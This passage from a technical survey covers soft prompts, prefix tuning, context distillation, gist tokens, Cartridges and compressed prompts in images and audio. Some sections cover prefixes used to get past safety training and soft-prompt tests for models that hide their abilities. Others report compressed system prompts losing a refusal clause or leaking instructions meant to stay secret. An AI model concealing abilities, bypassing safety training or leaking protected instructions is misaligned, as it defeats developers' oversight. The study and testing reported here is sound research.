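That proof applies to ideal predictors and ordinary tokens. The evidence for soft vectors is experimental. Six soft vectors improved the predictions for the two-coin mixture but did not make them optimal, and 25 did not make them optimal either. Adjusting all the weights made the predictions optimal, as did using LoRA on the transformer.

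### Why some proofs promise arbitrary control

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any chosen accuracy, there is a transformer that can approximate every function in a very broad class if it is given the right soft prompt. The class contains all functions that map sequences of vectors to sequences of vectors and whose output changes at no more than a fixed rate as the input changes. The proof divides the possible inputs and outputs into a finite grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and assigns each function its own prompt. It then constructs a transformer that computes whichever function the prompt specifies.

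The network therefore contains, from the start, everything the prompt can call up. With only ten possible inputs and ten possible outputs, it would have to contain ten billion functions, and no ordinary training run would produce such a network. The same paper also proves limits for more ordinary transformers. If a single-layer transformer meets some mild conditions, no soft prompt of any length can make it reproduce certain simple sets of examples.

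Later proofs use simpler constructions. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) describes one that uses a single attention head and a number of layers proportional to sequence length. Abbasi and Hooshmand note that this proof does not show that training can find the required prefix.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, use a network with one attention layer and random, untrained weights instead of special ones. They prove that, for any reasonably smooth function, there is almost always a soft prompt that makes the network approximate it. Each vector in the prompt stores a sample point and the function's output there. The vector's key attracts more attention the closer the user's input is to that point, and its value supplies the stored output. The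 network therefore returns an average of the stored outputs, weighted towards the nearest points, which is a standard statistical method called kernel regression.

This doesn't conflict with the limit on attention, because the user's input in Hsu and Lai's setting is a single vector, so there are no words whose attention to one another would have to change. The method also needs many vectors. For a function of two variables, the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of vectors, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many. In this proof, as in Petrov and colleagues' two constructions, the vectors contain the answers and the model only has to look them up. A developer would therefore need to know the right answer to every request in advance, and would then have little use for the model.

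Written prompts lack this universality. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can be steered by written prompts to every possible set of answers, even if prompt length can grow polynomially with answer length. They note that this is consistent with the results on soft prompts, because those allow vectors outside the vocabulary or use specially built transformers. They also prove that finding the best written prompt is NP-hard, even for a task with one question and one answer, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. These results concern the worst case, and people find useful prompts every day.

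Two further theorems concern the prompt's length. If the prompt is much longer than the question and answer, the model ends up giving the same answer to all questions that have the same length and the same last token. If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, it barely changes the average probability of the answer's tokens. The second result is compatible with "Respond in Spanish" producing a long answer in Spanish, because the theorem considers each token given all the tokens before it. Once an answer has begun in Spanish, a model would probably continue in Spanish without the instruction, so the prompt has to affect only the first few words. Earlier text doesn't help in the same way with an instruction never to mention prices, because that instruction may first matter on the tenth page. Yu and colleagues do not calculate how long an answer would have to be before a real model stopped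 following it.

### The dispute over attention patterns

Wang and colleagues, who introduced PrefixMemory-Tuning, measured attention patterns in large language models with many layers and found that prefixes changed them considerably, more so as the prefix grew longer. The prefixes still performed badly, so Wang and colleagues reject the idea that prefixes perform poorly because they cannot change attention. They think the single-layer formula describes shallow transformers well but not deep ones.

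They are right that attention can change, and Petrov and colleagues had already derived how. The prefix in the first layer shifts that layer's outputs, which are the inputs to the second layer. Suppose every position gives the first prefix the same weight $\alpha$, and ignore the other components between the two layers. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that position $i$ originally gave to position $j$ in the second layer, their result reduces to

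$$s'_{ij} = (1-\alpha)^2\, s_{ij} + \alpha(1-\alpha)\, b_j,$$

leaving out terms that are the same for every $j$ and so have no effect on the attention weights. The number $b_j$ depends on the prefix and on token $j$, but not on token $i$.

This is enough to change which of two tokens gets more attention. If the tokens originally have scores of 1 and 0, they get 73% and 27% of the attention. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $b$ equal to 0 for the first token and 4 for the second, the new scores are 0.25 and 1, and the shares become 32% and 68%. So a prefix can, for example, make the whole text attend more to numbers or less to names. At this stage, it can't introduce a new rule about which tokens attend to which. Counting repeated numbers requires such a rule, because each number has to attend to its own duplicates.

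The effects of a prefix are harder to analyse in models with more layers, and the better evidence comes from experiments. Petrov and colleagues returned to the counting task with a model of four layers and four heads. A prefix of 12 vectors scored 0%. LoRA, applied only to the feedforward parts and with the same number of trainable values, scored 92%, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few trainable values.

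Wang and colleagues' measurements show that the popular version of the claim, that a prefix cannot change attention, is wrong for deep models. They do not show that a prefix can teach such a model a new skill. A prefix could change attention a great deal and still perform badly if the changes available to it were often the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also found that the shifts a trained prefix produced were concentrated in a few directions, which is consistent with Petrov and colleagues' finding that prefixes use little of the space open to them.

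### Soft prompts as a test for hidden skills

If a prefix can only call up skills that a model already has, then training one is a way to find out what those skills are. Petrov and colleagues suggest that when a prefix fails on a task, the model probably lacks something that the task requires. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, turns the idea into a measurement. The distance between a model $M$ and a behaviour is the smallest number of soft vectors that brings the loss $L$ on data $D$ down to a threshold $T$:

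$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{\,n : L(M, D, n) \le T\,\}.$$

The fewer vectors a behaviour needs, the more accessible it is. Nordby wants to use this measure on future models that might conceal their abilities. An evaluator who types questions may never find the right one, whereas gradient descent works directly on the model's internals. Nordby prefers soft prompts to prefix tuning and LoRA because those methods reach deeper into the model and might add abilities that no input could have brought out.

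Nordby's trials used Pythia, a family of small open models. One task was to repeat a string indefinitely. In the model with 70 million weights, one vector reduced the loss for repeating a single token from 19.1 to 1.81, and four vectors reduced it to almost zero. In the model with 410 million weights, one vector reduced it to 0.158. Strings of nine tokens needed 64 vectors before the loss came close to zero. Soft prompts of up to 64 vectors did not improve ordinary prediction of text from the models' own training data, as one would expect if the models were already predicting such text as well as they could.

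A high count can also mean that the training went badly. With 16 vectors, the largest of these models had a loss of 1.40 on strings of five tokens but only 0.557 on strings of nine, which should be harder. Nordby attributes this to unstable training. Failing to elicit a skill is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, particularly as soft prompts made a capable chat model worse on most datasets in Belanec and colleagues' comparison.

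Success can also mislead about what the model had already learned, because the vectors may supply the skill themselves. Genewein and colleagues trained soft prompts for an untrained transformer with random weights and got close to the best possible predictions for the two-coin mixture. The predictions quickly got worse beyond the 50 flips used in training, and the same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. Hsu and Lai's theorem shows how vectors can supply a skill in principle, by carrying a table of answers into a random network.

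One way to check whether a prefix's success depends on what the model has learned is to train the same kind of prefix on a copy of the model with random weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) made this comparison, using prefixes to test what information GPT-2 encodes. On the random copy, prefixes did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. On the trained model, they matched or outperformed conventional probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. So most of the prefixes' success in this case must have come from what GPT-2 had learned.

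### What the limits mean for instructions

A written instruction at the start of the input is a special case of a prefix, so it has the same limits. "Respond in Spanish" cannot reorder the first layer's attention within the question that follows it, and it works only on a model that has learned Spanish. A prefix that holds the sentence's own keys and values has the same effect as the sentence, so these limits are no reason to doubt that learned vectors could replace such an instruction.

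When an instruction comes after the text it refers to, as in "Translate the passage above", its keys and values depend on that text, as they do in T5's encoder. A fixed set of keys and values therefore cannot reproduce them for every passage, but soft vectors in the same position could. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether prompts in this position can do more than prompts at the start.

The two-coin result assumes that the prompt consists of sample flips, so it doesn't show that some behaviours are beyond any prompt. A prompt could instead describe the mixture in words, such as "pick one of these two coins at random and keep flipping it." Genewein and colleagues show that a prompt can make an ideal predictor follow any such mixture if its training included sequences that open with a short program specifying what follows, though they call this construction artificial. Chat models may be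 closer to it than coin-flip predictors are, because much of their training pairs a description of some behaviour with an example of it. The two-coin limit therefore probably applies less to instructions than to examples.

Even if a prefix can only select among a model's existing skills, it could select ones that developers trained the model not to use. Models learn many such skills in pretraining, and Petrov and colleagues argue that prompts can break through the later training because it hides unwanted skills instead of removing them. A prefix may do this more effectively than text. Results in which six soft vectors outperformed every six-flip prompt suggest as much. A prefix can do at least what a written prompt of the same length can, but it cannot make a model do arbitrary things.

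A learned prefix is guaranteed to copy a prompt exactly only if it has as many vectors as the prompt has tokens. Company system prompts can run to thousands of tokens. A prefix of 20 vectors can shift an attention head's output in only 20 independent directions, so it cannot in general reproduce everything a long prompt does inside the model. Only experiments can show whether it brings the model's answers close enough, because that depends on how much of the long prompt affects them.

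## Converting a written prompt into vectors or weights

Context distillation trains a model to respond as if it had been given a written prompt. A teacher model receives the prompt and a student model does not. Both process the same requests, and training changes the student until its output probabilities match the teacher's. Training can change the student's weights, which produces a new model that doesn't need the prompt, or it can keep the weights frozen and change only some vectors placed before the request, which produces an input that replaces the prompt.

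### The objective

For a prompt $p$, a request $r$ and an answer $y$ written by the teacher, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_0(\cdot \mid p, r)} \sum_t D_{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot \mid p, r, y_{<t})\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid r, y_{<t})\big).$$

The teacher $P_0$ is the original model, which stays fixed, and $P_\theta$ is the student. At each token of the answer, the loss compares their next-token probabilities.

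Suppose the prompt is "Respond in Spanish", the request is a question about the weather, and the teacher answers "Hace sol" ("It's sunny"), with one token per word. To keep the sums short, let there be only two candidates at each position. The teacher opens with "Hace" with probability 0.9 and "It's" with 0.1, while the untrained student has 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence at the first token is

$$0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.05} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.95} \approx 2.38.$$

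At the second token, the input to both models includes "Hace". The teacher assigns "sol" a probability of 0.8 and "frío" (cold) 0.2, while the student assigns them 0.7 and 0.3, so the divergence is only 0.03. The loss for this answer is therefore about 2.40, nearly all of it from the first token, where the language is chosen. If training raises the student's probability of "Hace" to 0.6, the first token's divergence falls to 0.23.

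The gradient with respect to the student's score for a token is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Here it is −0.85 for "Hace" and +0.85 for "It's", so a step of gradient descent raises the score for "Hace" and lowers the score for "It's". Training only on the words the teacher generated would discard its probabilities for other words.

### Distillation into weights

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the technique in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They used a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations to make models with no assistant training behave like assistants. The prompt took up much of the models' 8,192-token context, so they distilled it into the weights by training a model without the prompt to match the prompted model's predictions on text from a large corpus.

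Fine-tuning the model on the prompt's text is simpler but has a different effect. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its context predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning a model on the list makes it more likely to write such lists, but doesn't train it to begin with 64.

The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on tests of toxic language. Contractors who chatted with both preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence that distillation lost something.

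Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, measured a larger loss. Their teacher received a task description with four examples, and their student received only the raw input, such as a review with no indication of what to do with it. Averaged over ten tasks, the teacher scored 43.4 on ROUGE-L. Distillation raised the student's score from 9.0 to 34.7, closing about three quarters of the gap.

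A student can also match its teacher for the wrong reason. Snell and colleagues trained a student to perform a different task for each of four index numbers, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each task always came with its own type of text, the student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, so it was evidently relying on the type of text and mostly ignoring the number. Mixing the types of text reduced the score with a wrong number to 16%. The requests used in distillation therefore affect which cue the student follows, and a test on the same mixture of requests would not reveal that it had learned the wrong one.

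By 2026 researchers were applying the method to system prompts. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained the student on answers it wrote itself, because a student trained only on its teacher's text may not recover from its own errors. They also reversed the divergence to $D_{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$, which penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not and is more lenient about omissions. For example, if the teacher adds a warning to 10% of its answers and the student to 0.1%, the divergence is 0.37 in the original direction and 0.10 in the reversed one.

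With a system prompt for medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.2%. The student distilled from the prompted model reached 76.7% without the prompt. On a safety task, the prompt raised Llama 3.2 3B from 30.7% to 69.5%, and distillation raised it to 83.1%. These are good results for a developer, but the student did not copy the prompted model's behaviour, since it scored 14 points higher on the safety task.

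A student model trained to absorb a prompt can lose accuracy when it receives the prompt again, although the prompt should change nothing if the student has fully absorbed it. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fell in eight of 14 combinations of models and tasks, and that the prompt often turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The usual loss doesn't cover the student with the prompt present, so training does nothing to keep its response to the prompt stable. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the student's outputs with and without the prompt. This lowered the share of correct answers that the prompt turned wrong in 12 of the 14 cases, and the average reduction was 7.2 percentage points.

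A distilled model has no instruction in its input. These experiments show that a prompt's effect can persist without its text, but they are not evidence that a vector, an image or any other input can produce that effect.

### The same objective with a frozen model

A trainer can produce an input instead of a new model by replacing $P_\theta(\cdot \mid r, y_{<t})$ in the loss with $P_0(\cdot \mid v, r, y_{<t})$ and optimising only the vectors $v$. Prompt matching, which Bailey and colleagues used on images, has nearly the same objective but optimises pixels.

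In the simplest demonstration, the blog post *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (April 2026), Maher trained four vectors for Gemma 3 4B to imitate the prompt "Be concise". The vectors reduced the KL divergence from the prompted model by 97% compared with using no prompt.

"Be concise" is only a few tokens long, so four vectors should have room for an exact copy of its embeddings. The 97% is therefore not evidence of compression, but it does show that gradient descent got close to the instruction's effect by matching outputs, without using the words. The vectors closed 99% of the gap when Maher placed them inside a sentence frame such as "Be ___", a change meant to help the model describe them.

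Maher also tried a target with no known written form. Adding a fixed vector to the model's activations made it write like a brooding literary narrator. Soft prompts trained to imitate this reproduced the style but closed only 76% of the gap without a frame and 66% with one.

The difference that remains after closing 97% of the gap depends on the gap's original size. If the original divergence was 2, then 0.06 remains, and by Pinsker's inequality no outcome can differ in probability by more than 17 percentage points. If it was 20, then 0.6 remains and the limit is 55 points.

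Long prompts are a harder test. Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, compressed system prompts of up to 3,000 tokens into one vector. They first trained a general-purpose vector that makes the frozen model repeat whatever text precedes it. They then trained a vector for each system prompt with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}.$$

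The first term is low if the model reproduces the prompt's text when given the prompt's vector followed by the repeating vector. The second term is the distillation loss on users' questions.

Dong and colleagues tested the vectors on role-play, where GPT-4o compared the answers with reference answers, and on school mathematics. On average, the single vector achieved 98.9% of the full-prompt score. This percentage is hard to interpret when the prompt barely affects the score, as in mathematics, where Llama 3.2 1B got 96% of the full-prompt score with no prompt. The last column below instead gives the share of the prompt's benefit that the vector kept, calculated from the reported scores.

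| Model | Task | No prompt | Full prompt | One vector | Share of benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Role-play | 17.7 | 47.6 | 46.7 | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mathematics | 42.0 | 43.6 | 43.0 | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Role-play | 60.4 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 73.7 | 82.0 | 81.7 | 97% |
| Qwen3 4B | Role-play | 38.8 | 94.5 | 92.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3 4B | Mathematics | 70.0 | 82.4 | 83.2 | 106% |

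One vector cannot reproduce everything that 3,000 tokens do inside a model, so much of that activity must have had little effect on the answers in these tests.

The comparison methods help explain why the training target matters. One was a vector trained only to make the model recite the system prompt. With it, Llama 3.2 1B won 0.08% of the role-play comparisons, far fewer than with no prompt. So a vector can hold the whole text of an instruction without making the model follow it. Ordinary soft prompts, trained on example answers, also did badly. On Llama 3.1 8B, one soft vector scored 46.7 in role-play, about 14 points lower than with no prompt, and 16 vectors scored 28.5.

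### Gist tokens

Training a new vector for every prompt is slow. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, instead trained a model to compress prompts itself. They added a special gist token to the vocabulary and placed one or more copies of it between the instruction and the user's input. They also restricted attention. Position $i$ may attend to position $j$ according to

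$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j > i, \\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ comes after the gist tokens and } j \text{ before them,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first line is the normal rule that a position cannot attend to later ones, and the second is new. If the input is "Translate to French", then a gist token, then "The cat", the gist token can attend to the instruction, but "The cat" and the answer can attend only to the gist token and what follows it. The model can produce "Le chat" only if the gist token's keys and values carry the instruction, so ordinary fine-tuning on instructions and answers teaches the model to put the instruction there. After fine-tuning, the model can compress a new prompt in one pass. The host stores the gist token's keys and values as a prefix and can delete the prompt's text.

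Mu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, on about 130,000 examples. The human-written test prompts averaged 26 tokens, and a single gist token replaced each prompt, compressing them 26-fold on average. ChatGPT compared the answers with those of a model trained the same way but without the restriction on attention. A win rate of 50% means equal quality.

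LLaMA's win rate was 48.6% on instructions from the training set with new inputs, 49.7% on new instructions of the same kind, and 45.8% on the human-written ones. FLAN-T5's win rate fell from 50.8% on the first set to 42.5% on the last. Extra gist tokens did not help much, and using ten made LLaMA worse in some tests. When Mu and colleagues instead compressed each instruction to the first token of its most distinctive word, the results were barely better than with no instruction.

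Even on familiar instructions, however, the gist model and the uncompressed model gave identical answers only about half the time. Some of these differences may come from training the two models separately.

Gist tokens also depend on the prompt being short. Petrov, Sandler and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, repeated the method on Gemma 2 2B. The method handled instructions of about 20 tokens well at up to tenfold compression. It did much worse on datasets whose passages averaged between 163 and 3,475 tokens, even with one gist token for each token of text, which in principle would let the model copy everything. On two of the datasets, results at this ratio were close to those with no passage at all.

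The failure therefore had little to do with lack of space. One cause is that gist tokens delay information by a layer. In an ordinary model, the user's question can draw on what one layer computed about the passage in the next layer. With gist tokens, the next layer has to summarise the passage first, so the question can use the summary only in the layer after that. Petrov and colleagues also suggest that the same weights cannot easily learn to copy text and answer questions at once. Averaging neighbouring activations worked better than gist tokens on most of the longer datasets. Results improved further with a version that used separate weights for compression, spread the gist tokens through the passage and moved activations down one layer.

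### Cartridges

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) applied context distillation to documents of 100,000 tokens or more. The KV cache for a 128,000-token text takes 84 gigabytes on Llama 70B. A Cartridge is a much smaller cache whose values are trained directly, as in prefix tuning, while the model stays frozen.

The first attempt trained the cache to predict the document's text. The trained cache memorised the document perfectly in 107 times less memory than the normal cache, but the model did badly at almost everything except reciting it. The vector that could only recite a system prompt failed in the same way.

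Their solution, self-study, generates different training data. The model receives a section of the document and talks to itself about it, starting from varied prompts that ask for summaries, facts or connections between distant parts. Eyuboglu and colleagues then distil these conversations, training a student that has only the Cartridge to match a teacher that has the section in its context. Averaged over several benchmarks, the results matched those with the full document and used 38.6 times less memory. They also built a Cartridge from a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, although the model could take in only about 130,000 tokens at once.

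They reported that separately trained Cartridges could be joined and queried together, but this did not hold at larger scale. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, trained one Cartridge for each of 20 fictional patient records. With only the relevant Cartridge loaded, Qwen3 8B answered 73.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly. With all 20 loaded it answered 26.0% correctly, below the 37.5% it scored with no records. Each Cartridge had been trained as if it were the only one, and the model could not pick out the relevant one. When Hardalov and colleagues trained the Cartridges together, with irrelevant ones often present, accuracy with all 20 loaded rose to 77.8%.

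Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Cartridges++*, tested requests that had nothing to do with the stored document. They separate two conditions that a compressed cache $C$ for a document $x$ should meet:

$$R^+ = \mathbb{E}_{r \in \text{related}}\, D\big(P(\cdot \mid x, r)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid C, r)\big), \qquad R^- = \mathbb{E}_{r \in \text{unrelated}}\, D\big(P(\cdot \mid r)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid C, r)\big).$$

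$R^+$ measures how much the model's answers to questions about the document differ from those it would give with the full text, and $R^-$ measures how much the cache changes its answers to all other questions. Self-study trains only on conversations about the document, so it reduces $R^+$ but does not limit $R^-$.

With a Cartridge loaded, models did worse on general knowledge and on following simple instructions, and some cited the document in answers to unrelated questions. These problems were worse than with the full document in the context. When the document lacked the evidence needed to answer a question, models also tended to answer as though it were there instead of declining. Compared with Cartridges, methods that shrink a cache by deleting entries led to less accurate answers about the document but interfered less with other tasks.

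Laguna and colleagues found two remedies. Adding general requests to the training data, with the unprompted model as teacher, helped considerably even when those requests made up only 1% of the data. A separate program that removes the Cartridge when a request looks unrelated was correct more than 90% of the time. The failure therefore came from what the training covered, not from compression itself.

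Compressing only part of the context is a more cautious option. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a frozen Qwen3.5 9B matched its uncompressed accuracy of 97.2% on a long-text benchmark after 1,468 learned vectors replaced about a million tokens, or roughly 700 tokens per vector. The replaced tokens were only 16% of those eligible for compression, and the rest stayed unchanged.

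### Instructions, facts and exact wording

For a rule such as "respond in Spanish", the vectors only have to select a skill that the model already has. A patient record may contain hundreds of facts that the model could not predict, each relevant to a different question, and the vectors have to supply them all. Success with "Be concise" is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on documents. A Cartridge may also answer questions about a document correctly and still disturb how the model follows instructions in general, so its success does not show that the same method would preserve an instruction.

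An information-theoretic limit explains part of the difference. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, derive a lower bound on the probability of error from a standard result, Fano's inequality:

$$P_e \ge \frac{H(Y \mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

$H(Y \mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, and $B$ is the size of the compressed memory, both in bits. $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. Suppose the question asks for a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, which carries 128 bits. A model relying on a 64-bit memory would answer incorrectly at least 49% of the time, however well the memory was trained. Specifying whether to answer in Spanish or English takes one bit.

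A learned vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, enough in principle to encode about 3,600 tokens from a vocabulary of 262,000. In practice the limit is lower, because a model has to be able to extract the information from the vector.

In *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a text gist tokens preserve. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to compress long texts in segments, then trained another model to reconstruct the words from the gist tokens. The second model recovered 77% of the original tokens at fourfold compression and 10% at 32-fold.

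Compression hurt performance more when answers had to be exact. With the best design at fourfold compression, scores fell from 61.8 to 60.6 for answering questions from retrieved documents, and from 93.9 to 40.6 for recalling specific items planted in a text. When the models had to repeat a 32-digit identifier, they often started correctly but went wrong partway through.

Models were worst at recalling unexpected details from compressed text. Deng and colleagues inserted a word into a text and later asked models for it. At eightfold compression, models recalled the word 50.7% of the time if it was related to the text's subject and 35.8% if it was not. At fourfold compression, the two rates were almost the same. A system prompt may contain unexpected details, such as an unusual exception in a refund policy, and these may be the ones its author most needs the model to follow.

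Hardalov and colleagues found a similar pattern in Cartridges. Accuracy on the patient records fell only from 81.1% to 77.3% as compression rose from twofold to a hundredfold. On financial reports full of tables, where calculations need exact figures, it fell from 62.7% to 23.0%.

### Whether an average can hide a missing clause

Suppose a company's system prompt has twenty clauses, one of which tells the model to refuse requests for a customer's home address. Such requests make up one in 200. With the full prompt the model refuses 99% of them, and with a compressed version 1%. The divergence on that choice is 4.5. On all other requests the compressed version is nearly perfect, with a divergence of 0.01. The average is

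$$0.005 \times 4.5 + 0.995 \times 0.01 \approx 0.032.$$

If the average divergence with no prompt was 2, this compressed prompt has closed 98.4% of the gap, even though it has lost the clause entirely. If the test set contains no requests for an address, the score rises to 99.5%.

Averaging the loss over tokens can also hide a failure to capture one clause of the prompt. Ye et al. and Dong et al. both divide the loss by the length of the answer, so an instruction that affects a single word of a long reply contributes very little. Colaco and Lahjouji make the more general point that two compressed memories with the same size and average error can behave quite differently on the queries that matter.

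Deleting entries from a cache to compress it can make a model stop following some of the instructions in its prompt. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five compression methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using prompts that contained several instructions. Each method deletes keys and values according to a rule, such as keeping those that have attracted the most attention. As compression increased, some instructions failed much earlier than others, including those about which language to use. Models nearly always followed these under light compression, but compliance then dropped quickly.

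Chen and colleagues wrote system prompts that first told the model not to reveal its instructions and then gave it a task, such as following a rule about format. They compressed only the system prompt. Models still did the task well at high compression, but they began to disclose the prompt when a user simply asked for it. A test of the task alone would have missed this failure. Disclosure became rarer again at the highest compression, because by then the model had lost the text it would have disclosed.

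The deletion rules had removed more of the first part than of the second. Reversing the order of the two parts worsened performance on the task instead, though the effect varied by method. Deleting equally from each instruction reduced disclosure, as did protecting a few chosen words from deletion.

These remedies rely on knowing which cache entries belong to which clause. The numbers in a soft prompt, a gist token or a Cartridge do not divide up in this way, so a missing clause can be found only through the model's behaviour. Dong and colleagues include a term for reconstructing the prompt's text, which may help to keep rare clauses, but their role-play and mathematics scores do not test clauses one by one. A suitable test would use requests designed to trigger each clause $c$ and report the worst result,

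$$\max_c\; \mathbb{E}_{r \in R_c}\, D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid p, r)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid v, r)\big),$$

where $R_c$ is the set of requests for that clause. In the example above, this gives 4.5 instead of 0.032. Writing those requests requires the original prompt, so a host that stores only the compressed version can no longer run the test.

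## Written and spoken words inside images and audio

Written or spoken instructions can reach a model without passing through the tokenizer. If someone types "Respond in Spanish" into a picture or says it aloud, the model receives image or audio vectors instead of token embeddings. This requires neither training nor access to the model's weights.

### How a model reads text in a picture

Software has long extracted text from images with optical character recognition (OCR), a separate step that identifies the letters. Most vision-language models have no such step and instead learn to read from images paired with the right text. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built to transcribe documents. The company trained it on 30 million PDF pages in about 100 languages, along with other images, and it learned to predict each page's text token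 by token.

Models seem to transcribe words in an image in much the same way as they copy a passage of text. In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) searched the attention heads of Qwen2-VL-2B, the separate attention calculations within each layer, for those that gave most weight to the image patches showing a word while the model was writing that word. They also ranked the heads by how well they copied words from earlier text. The two top-20 lists shared 13 heads for running text and 17 for tables. Disabling the top 20 copying heads raised the error in transcribing images from 0.11 to 0.62, on a scale where 0 is perfect.

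Huangfu and colleagues then made pairs of images that differed in a single character. They kept the attention weights from one image and swapped in the other image's values at that character's patches. Doing this in the shared heads moved the model's prediction strongly towards the other character, while random heads had much less effect. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) had proposed that the heads that read images work independently of those that copy text. That study focused on finding short answers in images, which may explain part of the disagreement.

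The model starts drawing on the picture for its answer before it has turned the picture into words. *VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) traced this in Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers. The answer drew on the image between layers 14 and 30, but the written words could be decoded from the model's internal vectors only from layer 24. Shi estimates that 81% of what the answer took from the image came before the characters had become words.

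Whether an instruction written in an image works depends on the model's generation. Zhang and colleagues optimised images that made three models answer in Spanish, but found that those models could not recognise even black words on a white background, so an image of the words "respond in Spanish" would not have affected them. Newer models read such text easily.

### How a model takes spoken instructions

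Speech works similarly. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, describe models in which separate encoders for sound and images feed one shared language model, so speech can reach the language model without being transcribed. At Gemma 4's rate of one vector per 40 milliseconds, a four-second spoken instruction takes up 100 positions in the sequence, far more than the same words would as text.

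Those vectors also carry things that a transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026) tested a speech model with text input and with speech input. The model scored higher with text on questions about what someone said (70.4 to 53.3) and higher with speech on questions about how it sounded (50.6 to 44.1).

### How much text an image can carry

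Research on storing long documents as pictures gives the best measurements of how faithfully image vectors carry text. The aim is to save computation, since one image vector can stand for several text tokens. *VTCBench* (2025), a set of tests for this technique, defines the compression ratio as

$$r = \frac{N_T}{N_I},$$

where $N_T$ is the number of text tokens and $N_I$ the number of image vectors that replace them.

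DeepSeek-OCR's encoder cuts an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches and merges them into 256 vectors. Wei and colleagues tested the model on 100 pages of English, using smaller images that become 64 or 100 vectors.

| Text tokens on the page | Ratio and accuracy with 100 vectors | Ratio and accuracy with 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 6.7×, 98.5% | 10.5×, 96.5% |
| 900–1,000 | 9.7×, 96.8% | 15.1×, 85.9% |
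| 1,200–1,300 | 12.6×, 87.1% | 19.7×, 59.1% |

The last row is based on only four pages. Even so, these vectors preserved wording much better than the gist tokens that Deng and colleagues tested. A second model recovered 77% of the original tokens from those gist tokens at fourfold compression. The comparison is rough, because the texts differed and DeepSeek-OCR was trained mostly to transcribe.

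Some of this accuracy comes from guessing. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), Liang, Ying and colleagues corrupted the sentences and words on the page so that the model could no longer predict the text from its context, and accuracy dropped from about 90% to 20%. The model also broke down completely at around 10,000 text tokens. *RAGOCR* (2026) reports that a successor, DeepSeek-OCR 2, changes how the model works out reading order on complicated pages, but it doesn't discuss the guessing. A model reading a heavily compressed picture of a system prompt might therefore get the ordinary sentences right but replace an unusual exception or a reference number with a plausible invention.

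General-purpose models need lower compression ratios. In *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, Ge (2026) chose settings for four of them that kept the models nearly as accurate as they were with text. These settings compressed the input less than twofold. Qwen3.8-27B correctly transcribed 98.7% of the words in a set of articles at 1.36-fold compression. Kimi-K3, a much larger model, transcribed 99.8% at 1.78-fold.

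The limits on compression matter for long system prompts stored as images of pages, but not for short instructions. Gemma 4 converts a picture into 280 vectors by default, which is ample room to represent a three-word instruction such as "Respond in Spanish".

### Reading text and using it

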